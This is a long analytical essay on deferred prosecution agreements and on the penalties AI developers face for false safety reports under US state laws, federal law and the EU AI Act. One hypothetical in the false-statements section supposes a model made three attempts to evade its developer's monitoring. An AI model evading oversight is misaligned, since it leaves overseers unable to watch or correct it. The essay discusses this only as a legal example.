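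The Pentagon would very likely have granted one. Boeing had remained a major military supplier after its 1989 conviction. In 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing space units from new contracts for about 20 months after employees had obtained a competitor's documents. Excluding part of Boeing was therefore feasible, at least when it had cheated in a military competition. No agency publicly proposed excluding even part of the company over the 737 MAX. In March 2025, with the fraud charge still pending and a trial approaching, the government chose Boeing to build the Air Force's next fighter, the F-47.

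The FAA was more willing to hurt Boeing's business. It kept the 737 MAX out of service for 20 months after the second crash, and after the door-plug accident it limited production to 38 a month. Both measures directly reduced sales without closing the company or depriving the armed forces of a supplier, and neither required a conviction.

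## Whether deferred prosecution changes how companies behave

Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken its deferred prosecution agreement, but hundreds of other companies have signed these agreements. In 2012 Lanny Breuer, who then headed the Justice Department's criminal division, said they had a "truly transformative effect" on particular companies and on corporate culture worldwide. Researchers who have tested such claims have reached different conclusions, partly because prosecutors do not choose at random which companies to convict.

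### The growth in agreements since the 1990s

The best early figures come from *The evolution of corporate criminal settlements* (Alexander and Cohen, 2015), which covers 486 criminal settlements by public companies and their affiliates from 1997 to 2011. For later years, *DPA Discounts* (Haugh and McCartney, 2024) gives averages for companies of all kinds. *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), by Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends companies, covers publicly announced settlements.

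| Period | DPAs and NPAs a year | Pleas or convictions a year | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2002 | 0.3 | About 19 pleas | Public companies |
| 2003–2006 | 10 | About 17 pleas | Public companies |
| 2007–2011 | 23 | About 29 pleas | Public companies |
| 2012–2021 | 38 | 136 convictions | All companies |
| 2022–2025 | No more than 21 | 62 pleas | All, if publicly announced |

The numbers of pleas in the first three rows are estimates from the percentages Alexander and Cohen give. Part of the jump after 2011 comes from adding private companies to the count. The figure of 21 is an upper limit because it includes cases that prosecutors publicly declined to charge.

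Prosecutors made fewer agreements after about 2022, with eight DPAs and six NPAs in 2025. Gibson Dunn notes that the decline began around the time of a September 2022 memorandum by Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, which changed how prosecutors decided on charges. The firm does not claim to know what caused the decline.

### Andersen, the 2003 memorandum and foreign bribery

Public companies signed two of these agreements in the six years before 2003 and 40 in the next four. Andersen's collapse may have caused the increase, but yearly counts cannot separate its effect from those of two other events around the same time. After a jury convicted Andersen in June 2002, the government set up a Corporate Fraud Task Force, and Larry Thompson signed his memorandum on charging companies seven months after the conviction.

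In a preliminary draft, *The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance*, De Franco, Small and Wahid (2019) stress the Thompson memorandum because it named deferral as an option. The memorandum's wording is a weak explanation for prosecutors' use of deferral, since Thompson wrote little about it. Prosecutors had also begun to defer corporate cases before a grand jury indicted Andersen. Gibson Dunn says it negotiated one of the first DPAs with the Justice Department's headquarters on December 30, 2001, more than two months before the indictment.

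Guilty pleas dipped slightly after Andersen's collapse and then rose well above their old level. They should have fallen if the collapse had frightened prosecutors into replacing convictions with agreements. Alexander and Cohen suggest that agreements may have extended criminal enforcement to more companies, which would mean that some of the companies involved might otherwise have faced no criminal case. Some replacement is still possible, because pleas might have risen even faster without the agreements.

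Foreign bribery explains little of the first increase but much of the second. *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (2020), a law journal article, describes how prosecutors revived the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials, after years of neglect. Public companies settled about ten such cases between 2003 and 2006. Even if all of them had ended in DPAs or NPAs, they would make up only a quarter of the 40 agreements in those years.

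After 2006, foreign-bribery settlements rose by about 12 a year and agreements of all kinds by 13. Some of the bribery settlements were guilty pleas rather than agreements, so other crimes must also have contributed to the increase in agreements. The bribery figures overstate the number of companies involved, because a parent and its subsidiaries often settle separately over the same scheme. The 20 settlements in 2010 involved seven public companies and their affiliates.

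After 2003, agreements accounted for only 8 percent of antitrust settlements and 3 percent of settlements over environmental and safety crimes. A general fear of destroying companies would probably have led prosecutors to use agreements more often in these cases too, although a polluting manufacturer may be more likely to survive a conviction than an auditor or a bank. Andersen's collapse probably helped make agreements respectable, but it cannot explain why their number more than doubled after 2006.

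### Large payments and routine discounts

Haugh and McCartney report that agreements made up, on average over ten years, about a fifth of the criminal cases that the Justice Department concluded against companies. They also say that agreements carry penalties about ten times as large as those that follow a conviction, but they cite figures only for 2021, when the average payment was about $142 million under an agreement and $11 million otherwise.

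One year is a weak basis for a general claim. Boeing signed its $2.5 billion DPA in January 2021, and a single settlement of that size would add $66 million to the average in a year with 38 agreements. Convicted companies also include many small businesses, which probably explains more of the tenfold gap than any extra severity in the agreements. Among American public companies, Shirley found average penalties of $71 million for agreements and $88 million for guilty pleas, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

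Large settlements have also shifted toward guilty pleas since 2021. Gibson Dunn found that every settlement worth $1 billion or more between 2022 and 2025 included a guilty plea. In 2025, pleas brought in $3.1 billion, while deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements brought in about $1.3 billion.

A large payment may not deter a company that made more from the crime. Haugh and McCartney tested this possibility with foreign-bribery agreements made since 2011. Prosecutors calculate a fine range for these agreements under the federal sentencing guidelines, even though no judge will pass sentence. They start with a base fine, often the company's gain from the crime, and multiply it by two numbers to get the bottom and top of the range. Both numbers depend on a culpability score, which rises if senior managers took part and falls if the company cooperated.

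VimpelCom, a telecommunications company, gained $523 million by bribing officials in Uzbekistan. Its culpability score of 8 meant multiplying that gain by 1.6 and 3.2, which gave a fine range of $837 million to $1.67 billion. Under its 2016 deferred prosecution agreement, the company agreed to pay $460 million, which was 45 percent below the bottom of the range and less than it had gained from the bribes.

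VimpelCom's discount was unusually large, but discounts were common. Of the 55 agreements with enough information, 44 set a penalty below the range and none set one above it. The average discount was 24 percent. In 16 cases the penalty was lower than the base fine, although repaid profits and fines from other agencies may have brought the total above the gain.

Haugh and McCartney think the discount has become routine. Department policy allowed up to 25 percent off for companies that cooperated but hadn't reported themselves, and prosecutors seem to have given about that much to nearly everyone. The pattern may extend beyond bribery. Law professor Kaleb Byars examined 39 DPAs from 2021 to 2024 and found that about two-thirds set penalties below the guideline range, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kaleb Byars on the Case for Judicial Review of Deferred Prosecution Agreements*.

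The discounts are real, but Haugh and McCartney's other main conclusion, that a company's culpability has no significant effect on what it pays, is less certain. The bottom of the range already depends on the culpability score. With a score of 3, VimpelCom's lower multiplier would have been 0.6, and the bottom of its range $314 million. If every company got the same discount from the bottom of its range, a less culpable company would still pay less, so the discounts do not show that prosecutors ignore culpability. Haugh and McCartney's statistical model could also easily miss the effect of culpability, because it adds the effects of the score and the base fine, whereas the guidelines multiply them.

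### Why counts of repeat offenders mislead

Critics often argue that these agreements fail because companies that sign them reoffend. In *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019), the consumer group Public Citizen counted 38 companies that faced new federal criminal enforcement after signing a DPA or an NPA, and concluded that such agreements do not prevent companies from breaking the law again.

Federal agencies had made more than 300 agreements by 2014, so the 38 companies are a minority, even though some companies signed more than one. The count also cannot show whether these companies would have offended less after a conviction. Large companies have more employees who might commit a crime, they attract more attention from investigators, and they are more likely to receive agreements. In Shirley's sample, companies that signed agreements had average assets of $74.6 billion, compared with $27.6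 billion for those that pleaded guilty.

Differences in company size can distort comparisons between DPAs and guilty pleas. Suppose every business unit has a 1 percent chance, over five years, of committing a crime that prosecutors discover. A company with two units has about a 2 percent chance of facing a new case, while one with 50 units has a 39 percent chance. If the small company pleaded guilty and the large one signed a DPA, the DPA would look about 20 times worse than the plea, even though it had no effect on the risk. Even if the DPA had halved the risk in every unit, the large company would still have a 22 percent chance of a new case.

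Lists of repeat offenders can also overstate reoffending, because they may include companies that committed no crime after their agreement. For example, a company may sign an agreement over bribery in 2010 and face a second case in 2013 over price-fixing that ended in 2008. The lists can understate reoffending too, because they omit crimes that investigators never find.

Public Citizen's evidence about enforcement is harder to dismiss. Of the 38 companies, 24 received at least one more DPA or NPA. The group found only seven cases in which the government punished a company for breaking an agreement, according to a summary of its report on the blog Progressive Charlestown, *Sweet Deals for Corporate Wrongdoers* (2019). UBS, Barclays and Aibel faced full prosecution, while the others had their agreements extended and sometimes paid more. A company's size may explain why it offends again, but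 not why prosecutors so rarely carry out the threat of prosecution on which a deferred charge depends.

### Comparing agreements with guilty pleas

Shirley partly avoided the problem of size by comparing each company with itself before and after its first settlement. She collected 127 agreements and 85 guilty pleas by American public companies from 2001 to 2018. For her main tests, she used conduct from 2003 onwards and controlled for nationwide changes from year to year.

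After signing an agreement, a company was about 14 percentage points less likely in a given year to commit a crime that federal prosecutors later punished. There was no clear change after a guilty plea. If the two kinds of settlement had the same effect, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 4 percent of the time. This is the best evidence that agreements reduce serious crime, though the simple count of repeat offenders points the other way.

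But most of the agreements concerned financial crimes such as bribery and fraud, while most of the pleas concerned other offences, especially pollution and breaches of food and drug law. When Shirley looked only at financial crimes, the advantage of agreements disappeared. The fall was 18 points after an agreement and 21 points after a plea, though the second figure is very uncertain because only 18 companies in her collection pleaded guilty to financial crimes.

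Part of the fall may also come from the study's method. A company enters the sample only because prosecutors found a crime there, so its record is likely to look better afterwards even if the settlement has no effect. If bribery schemes tend to last longer than pollution offences, the improvement will look larger for the companies that signed agreements. Shirley estimates that punishment follows two to four years after misconduct ends, and her data stop in 2018, so recent crimes may be missing too. She describes her results as associations and does not claim the agreements caused them.

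Shirley's findings on lesser offences are less favourable to agreements. Companies that signed one became about 7 points more likely to break federal, state or local regulations, while those that pleaded guilty showed no change. Shirley says in her summary that companies that signed agreements did worse than those that pleaded guilty, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among companies settling financial crimes, violations rose by 15 points after guilty pleas and 9 points after agreements, a difference that could also be due to chance.

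Shirley also looked for what caused the apparent fall in serious crime. Eighty-eight of the agreements required changes to a compliance programme and 36 required a monitor, but neither requirement was associated with a further fall in prosecuted crime. This weakens the claim, made by some prosecutors, that such reforms change how companies behave.

*Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) examined monitors in a sample of DPAs and NPAs. By Shirley's account, it found that companies committed fewer regulatory violations while a monitor was present and more after the monitor left. Companies may behave better under supervision without changing the habits that led to the misconduct.

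To measure how agreements affect shareholders and employees, De Franco and colleagues compared 109 companies that had signed them with 496 that the government had prosecuted. After three years, shareholder returns, adjusted for normal market returns, were 21.4 percentage points lower at the companies that had signed agreements. Sales growth was 11.2 points lower and employment growth was 11 points lower.

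This seems to contradict the argument that agreements protect innocent employees and investors. But if fragile companies were more likely to get agreements, the agreements could look harmful here because those companies might have shrunk under any settlement. The same selection problem may have made Markoff's convicted companies look sturdy. These early results also don't show whether the companies obeyed the law afterwards.

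All these studies follow companies that prosecutors have already caught, although much of the purpose of punishment is to deter others. In *Non-Prosecution of Corporations*, Alexander and Lee (2018) use an economic model to examine a trade-off. An NPA can win a company's help in exposing a crime, but if companies expect such leniency, fewer may bother to prevent crime. Comparing agreements with pleas cannot measure this loss of deterrence, because it would occur at companies outside the data.

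### Shorter agreements and fewer monitors in 2025

On May 12, 2025, the Justice Department's criminal division announced a new plan for white-collar enforcement. According to Gibson Dunn, the division told its prosecutors that it will often be enough to charge individuals and have the company face civil or administrative penalties. It also told them to keep agreements to three years or less in most cases, to consider ending existing ones early, and to use monitors only when necessary.

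The division also promised more firmly that it will publicly decline to prosecute companies that report themselves, cooperate fully and repair the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances. A company that narrowly misses these conditions will normally get an NPA of less than three years with no monitor, and 75 percent off the bottom of the fine range. With VimpelCom's fine range, a company that got this reduction would pay about $209 million, or two-fifths of its gain, apart from any repayment of profits.

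Prosecutors soon released several companies early. They ended DPAs with ABB, Honeywell and Stericycle months early, and an NPA with the chemicals company Albemarle more than a year early, saying that the companies had met their obligations. In September 2025 they also ended a monitorship at NatWest Markets, a British bank. Gibson Dunn also attributes the end of two monitorships at Glencore, a commodities company, to the new policy, but they ended in March, almost two months before the announcement.

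Prosecutors imposed no new monitor on any company in 2025, although they required a few to hire outside consultants. One of these arrangements, made by the US Attorney's Office in New Hampshire, has requirements similar to a traditional monitorship's. Boeing's consultant has less power than a monitor, because Boeing helps write the work plan and can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. A company with a monitor must normally adopt its recommendations unless the company persuades the Justice Department otherwise.

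Foreign-bribery enforcement also slowed. President Trump paused it in February 2025, and the department issued narrower guidelines in June. Only two companies settled criminal foreign-bribery cases that year, one through a DPA and the other by repaying its profits without being charged.

It is too early to say how far the new policy has reduced corporate enforcement overall. Gibson Dunn counted 74 settlements and public declinations in 2025, down from 104 in 2024 but not far below the 83 in 2023. Many of the 2025 cases began under the previous administration. The criminal division's policies also do not bind the local US Attorneys' Offices, which took part in 85 percent of the 2025 cases.

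The terms of the agreements have changed more clearly than the number of cases. Settlements with a fixed term lasted an average of 28 months in 2025, down from 33 the year before. Shorter terms and fewer monitors make an agreement cheaper for the company, and Shirley's results give little reason to think that monitors prevent serious crime. But if Gallo and colleagues are right that violations rise once a monitor leaves, ending a monitorship early could make that rise happen sooner.

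## What a frontier AI developer risks by filing a false report

Prosecutors can defer a charge only if a company may have committed a crime, and the newest American laws on frontier AI developers create no crimes. California, New York and Illinois forbid certain false statements about the dangers of AI models, but the penalties are civil fines. The European Union also relies on fines. A developer that lied in a report would risk a criminal conviction only under older, more general laws, such as the federal ban on lying to the government.

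### What developers must report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is structured much like the other two state acts. It covers any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

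A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It must report a serious safety incident within 15 days.

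New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for an incident report. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Of the three acts, only SB 315 requires an annual independent audit, beginning in 2028, according to a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

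Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, examine the models and order corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A second regulation, in force since August 10, sets out the procedure the Commission must follow in cases that may end in a fine. Companies can see the file and respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

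### Which false statements break the law

All three states forbid frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither ban mentions official filings, so both seem to cover blog posts and interviews as well. The civil fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but face no fine under these acts.

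| Law | State of mind | Who enforces it | Most a company can pay | Criminal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Bad faith, or an unreasonable statement | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No |
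| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Intent or negligence | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| Federal false-statements law (18 U.S.C. 1001) | Knowing and wilful | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 per count, or twice the gain or loss | Yes |
| Federal securities fraud | Intent to deceive; in civil cases, usually recklessness is enough | SEC, federal prosecutors and investors | Criminal fine of $25 million per count, or twice the gain or loss, plus civil penalties and damages | Yes, if wilful |

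The state acts exempt a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone does not protect a developer. The law used against Andersen was narrower because it required consciousness of wrongdoing.

Suppose a developer's head of safety writes in a quarterly summary that no model has tried to evade the company's monitoring. Her test team has logged three attempts, but she never asked them and believes what she wrote. A federal prosecutor would struggle to prove that she knew the statement was false. California's attorney general could still argue that it was unreasonable to make the claim without checking. If she had given the same answer to a formal request from the European Commission, the Commission could fine the company for negligence. The Commission's *Article 101*, the provision on fines, covers "incorrect, incomplete or misleading"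 information supplied in response to such a request.

A developer that stayed silent after a true report became false would be harder to punish. Boeing's fraud began when two pilots did not correct a statement that had been true when the company made it. An AI developer might likewise report in January that a person reviews every change its models make to their own training code, then drop the review in February. SB 53 imposes no general duty to correct an old statement. To be punished for a false report, the developer would have to make a new misleading statement, perhaps in its April summary, or leave out so much that the summary became misleading. If the developer's framework had promised the review, the state could fine it for breaking the framework, which is a separate violation.

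### When a false report is also a crime

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. An individual faces up to five years in prison. The Department of Justice has accepted since 2014 that "willfully" means knowing that the statement was unlawful, a stricter test than the one the Supreme Court set in Andersen's case.

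This law's main limit is its federal scope. A report that goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services is not a statement to the federal government. Courts have applied section 1001 to lies told to state agencies, but in programmes that a federal agency funded or supervised, and SB 53 is not one. The charge against Boeing, conspiracy to defraud the United States, has a similar limit. Boeing's case is the closest precedent for a false AI report, but prosecutors could not easily bring a similar one if a developer lied only to a state.

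A developer could still violate section 1001 by lying to a federal body that tests its models, even if the tests were voluntary. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a suitable federal rule in place of its own incident-reporting rule. If Congress or a federal agency created such a rule, developers that used it would report to the federal government, and a deliberate lie in those reports would be a federal crime.

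State criminal law could fill part of the gap. New York, for example, makes it a crime to knowingly file a false document with a public office, and the RAISE Act leaves other laws in force. Prosecutors would have to prove a deliberate lie and, for a felony conviction, usually an intent to defraud the state.

Securities law protects investors, so it applies to a false safety claim only if the claim would matter to a reasonable investor. Listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta make regular disclosures to the SEC, but the ban on securities fraud also covers private companies when they sell shares. A private developer that hid a dangerous flaw while raising billions of dollars from investors could therefore face a securities case.

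Investors can also sue for their own losses, and if the share price falls sharply, their claims could be far larger than any state fine. Under the state acts, however, only the attorney general can collect the fines, and New York and Illinois expressly state that their acts give private parties no right to sue.

### No automatic loss of a licence

None of these laws contains a rule like the one that barred convicted auditors from practising before the SEC. New York comes closest among the states. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. Illinois has a similar requirement from the same date.

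This works more like a register than a licence. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The penalty for a false entry is $1,000 for each day the company fails to correct it, in addition to any other penalty. Neither act gives the state an express power to remove a developer from the register for lying about its models.

The European Commission has a stronger power, which is to restrict a model's access to the EU market, according to *EU Begins Enforcing AI Act, Expanding Oversight of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. A provider that ignores a measure the Commission has requested also risks a fine under Article 101 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Losing the EU market would seriously hurt a company that sells worldwide, but the company would keep its customers elsewhere. The Commission would also have to decide to impose the restriction,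 whereas Andersen's disqualification was automatic.

A securities conviction would automatically bar a private developer for five years from using the exemption that American businesses most often use to sell shares privately, unless the SEC waived the ban. A developer that depended on new investment to pay for its computers might fear the ban more than the fine. It could still raise money in other ways, but they are slower or more restrictive.

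### The fines compared with revenue

Anthropic, one of the leading frontier developers, said in May 2026 that its annual run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, was $47 billion. At that rate, California's maximum fine of $1 million equalled about eleven minutes of revenue.

| Maximum penalty | Time to earn it at $47 billion a year |
|---|---|
| $1 million: one violation in California, or a first one in New York or Illinois | 11 minutes |
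| $3 million: a later violation in New York or Illinois | 34 minutes |
| $1.41 billion: 3% of annual turnover under Article 101 | 11 days |

The last figure assumes that turnover equals the run rate, but the Commission would use the previous financial year's turnover, so the limit for a company growing this fast would be lower. The €15 million alternative matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million, because 3 percent of €500 million is €15 million.

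State fines could add up if courts treated each document as a separate violation. If a developer repeated one lie in four quarterly summaries and six model reports in each of the three states, California could collect $10 million. New York and Illinois could each collect $28 million, which is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other nine. Even with violations counted in the way least favourable to the developer, the total of $66 million is only about twelve hours of revenue.

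Legislators in California and New York had considered larger fines. SB 53 originally limited fines to $10 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. To meet opponents' concerns, the bill's sponsors cut the limit to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and added the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. New York first set its limits at $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to the present amounts, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The governor signed the change on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

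The cuts made less difference to the largest developers than they might seem to. Even $10 million is less than two hours of revenue at Anthropic's May rate. For a company that had just passed the $500 million threshold, it would have been 2 percent of annual revenue. A fixed limit is hardest on the smallest companies it covers because, unlike a percentage, it doesn't grow with the business.

### When a lie would pay

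A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

**p × F > G**

where p is the chance that the authorities detect and punish the lie, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains by lying. The condition leaves out conscience, lost customers and prison, so it measures only what the fine contributes.

The following figures are invented for illustration. A developer finds that a new model's safeguards fail a test, and its own framework forbids release until they pass. Repairing them would take a month, and the delay would cost $100 million in profit, about 2.5 percent of one month's revenue at Anthropic's May rate. If the developer reports that the safeguards passed, it can release the model immediately and keep the $100 million.

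| Penalty if the authorities punish the lie | Chance of punishment needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| $1 million: one violation in California | Not even certainty would be enough |
| $66 million: ten violations in each of three states | Not even certainty would be enough |
| $200 million: a federal criminal fine of twice the gain | More than 50% |
| $1.41 billion: the highest fine under Article 101 | More than 7% |

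However large the gain, a federal fine of twice that amount can deter a company only if it thinks punishment is more likely than not. Prosecutors would also have to prove the gain to a jury.

A longer delay makes lying more attractive. If the repairs took two months and cost $200 million, the chance of punishment under Article 101 would have to exceed 14 percent to deter lying, while California's fine would stay at $1 million.

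### The fine that managers actually expect

The calculation should use the largest penalty that managers think the authority would impose, which may be far below the legal maximum. If they see a 10 percent chance of punishment and expect the full $1.41 billion fine under Article 101, the average cost of lying is $141 million. That is more than the $100 million gain, so the fine deters them.

Now suppose the managers believe that the Commission would never fine an important AI company more than $200 million. The average cost of the lie falls to $20 million and its expected profit is $80 million, although the law has not changed. To deter the developer, the Commission would have to convince it that more than half of such lies lead to a fine. If the managers expect a fine of no more than $100 million, even perfect detection would not be enough. Werle described the same problem with banks, and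 here it applies to a regulator's fine.

Under the state laws, replacing the maximum with a lower figure changes nothing in this example, because even an attorney general who demanded the full $1 million every time would not deter the lie. California's legislators set the maximum fine too low, at least for a developer as big as Anthropic. That is a more basic problem than officials who will not use the powers they have, which is the complaint behind "too big to jail." Officials' willingness to punish matters much more under Article 101 and the federal criminal laws.

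Besides a fine, a developer caught filing a false report could lose customers, face lawsuits from investors and find it harder to recruit researchers. In the example, a 20 percent chance of losing $600 million in these ways would mean an expected loss of $120 million, enough to deter the lie without any fine. Nobody knows how large these losses would actually be. Business customers can switch to another developer's model, as Andersen's clients could change auditors. But they can also see for themselves whether the model does its work well, and may care little about a false safety report.

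The formula also treats the company as a single decision-maker. The state acts fine the developer and set no penalty for the employee who wrote the false report. An executive whose bonus depended on the release date might therefore lie even when the lie would hurt the company. The prison terms in the federal laws could affect that executive's decision more than a fine whose cost falls on shareholders.

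### Whether developers have reason to mislead

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, argue that developers "face only weak incentives to mislead in their reports". Their workshop paper concerns models that companies use in their own research, which are especially hard for outsiders to examine. The argument relies on the written record that SB 53 creates by making developers publish their frameworks. Regulators can confront a company with that record if its safety claims later turn out to be false.

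This argument depends on the risk of exposure, so it could hold even if the fine were trivial. But a record helps expose a lie only if someone outside the company learns the truth, and Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may be unable to check a report. A developer could then understate the risks of its internal models. The quarterly summaries are especially hard to check because the states keep them confidential, so independent researchers cannot compare them with other evidence.

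The paper also describes several reasons a developer might want to hide something. Evidence of weak safeguards could damage its reputation, and admitting that its models work with little human oversight could attract regulators. Pressure to publish might also discourage a company from examining its own practices too closely. A developer that had avoided looking could sincerely deny knowing of a problem, and the state would have to show that the developer's ignorance was unreasonable.

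Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, is more pessimistic about the law. In a paper opposing SB 53 as a model for federal legislation, it warns that without independent outside checks, the act "risks being enforced only in fairly egregious cases". The attorney general would have to depend on press reports, employee tips and suspicion. The group was arguing for a stricter law, and it presented this as a risk rather than a prediction. Its reasoning is still persuasive, because a company that exaggerates how well its safeguards performed leaves less evidence than one that invents a test.

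But Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that SB 53 sets no minimum standard of safety, which gives Charnock and colleagues a better argument than their own. A company could admit that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk, and it can abandon a promise by publishing a new framework. The developer in the example could therefore have weakened its framework, published a justification within 30 days and released the model on time without lying.

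This is a serious weakness in a safety law, but it reduces the reward for lying to the state. California makes no decision about an AI model that matters as much to the developer as the FAA's training decision did to Boeing, so a developer that lies mainly avoids embarrassment and public pressure. Its incentive to mislead is probably weaker than Boeing's for now, although little in the published record explains why. The incentive would become much stronger if a later law let regulators block a release because of what a report said, and fines of $1 million would then be far too small. It is already stronger in the EU, where an honest answer can lead the Commission to demand changes to a model.

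Better detection would help under any of these laws. California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report violations. They are the most likely to know that a report is false. California's protection excludes contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill. Giving outside evaluators voluntary access to models can also help. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk report.

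The audits in Illinois should do more, because developers cannot refuse them. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor checks compliance with the section that contains the ban on false statements, and the lead auditor must sign the results. The developer has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

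The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Enron did. The act forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The act does not define "financial interest," so a court might have to decide whether an auditor could also sell the developer consulting services, as Andersen did to Enron.

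## Whether governments would punish a frontier AI developer

An auditor or an employee may expose a false report, but the authorities still have to decide what to do about it. KPMG and HSBC avoided convictions at least partly because officials feared the damage a conviction would do. The leading AI developers could also argue that convicting them would be damaging, because investors have put enormous sums into them and the American government wants to stay ahead of China in AI. Authorities nonetheless began acting against leading developers in 2026, when the Pentagon barred Anthropic from its supply chain and California sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

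### How the developers compare with the earlier companies

| Company | Would a conviction end its main business? | Could customers leave? | Main rivals | What governments needed from it | Feared effect of its failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Andersen | Yes, unless the SEC granted a waiver | Yes | Four | Audits of about 2,300 public companies | Disrupted audits and fewer auditors |
| KPMG | Yes | Yes | Three | Audits of public companies | Only three large auditors left |
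| HSBC | Only if a regulator revoked its American charter | Yes | Many | A stable banking system | Financial panic |
| PG&E | Not automatically | Hardly at all | None for most customers | Gas and electricity for millions of people | Loss of heat and light |
| Boeing | No, though its defence work might have needed waivers | With difficulty | One in large airliners | Military aircraft | Gaps in military supply and lost jobs |
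| OpenAI and Anthropic | Not automatically | Mostly yes | At least four | Tax revenue, military software and a lead over China | Losses for investors and disruption for business users |
| Google and Meta | Not automatically | Mostly yes | At least four | Much the same | Smaller, because AI is only one of their businesses |

OpenAI and Anthropic resemble Andersen most in how quickly they could lose customers and staff. A business that buys access to one developer's model can usually move to another's once it has adapted and tested its software. Researchers can resign, as Andersen's partners did. Both companies also rely on private investors, who might hesitate to fund a company under indictment.

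A charge alone could ruin a developer, even with no licence at stake. Suppose a developer has enough cash for eight more months of computing when prosecutors charge it, and the trial is a year away. If investors wait for the verdict, the company runs out of money four months before a jury could acquit it. The danger is much smaller if prosecutors announce the charge together with a plea or a DPA, because investors then know the cost at once.

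The comparison with Andersen is weakest on licensing, because none of the AI laws automatically ends a developer's right to do business after a conviction. A developer's customers also depend less on trust than Andersen's clients did, since they can test the product themselves. If the developer failed, another company could buy its models and take over its data centres, whereas Andersen's accountants could leave.

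OpenAI has four large rivals, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is as many as Andersen had. Customers of AI companies also don't face the independence rules that limit a company's choice of auditor. But the other developers might not have enough spare computers to take on all of OpenAI's users at short notice, so the number of rivals matters less than it might seem to.

A failed developer would also pose a danger that none of the earlier companies did. It would still hold models capable of attacking computer networks, and it would need money and staff to keep them secure. Prosecutors should therefore find a buyer or caretaker before bringing a charge that might close the company, but the danger doesn't justify a promise never to prosecute.

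### Enforcement in 2026

American authorities took several public steps against developers in 2026, but most of them concerned something other than a false report:

| Action | Main conduct at issue | Misleading statements alleged? | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon excludes Anthropic, March | Refusal to allow certain military uses | No | One designation struck down, another in force |
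| Florida sues OpenAI and its chief executive, June | Harm to ChatGPT users | Yes, to consumers | Pending in a state court |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, October | Safety incidents, safeguards and marketing | Under investigation | Investigation open |
| Eight states sue OpenAI, October | Harm to children and adults who use ChatGPT | Yes, to consumers | Pending |
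| California sues OpenAI, November | Unsafe testing of experimental models | Yes, about safeguards | Pending |

The Pentagon imposed the only immediate sanction in the table. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use" of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

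According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared on March 3 that Anthropic's presence in military systems was a "significant supply chain risk". His department ordered the company's products removed from its systems within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work. This was close to debarment, although no court had convicted Anthropic of anything.

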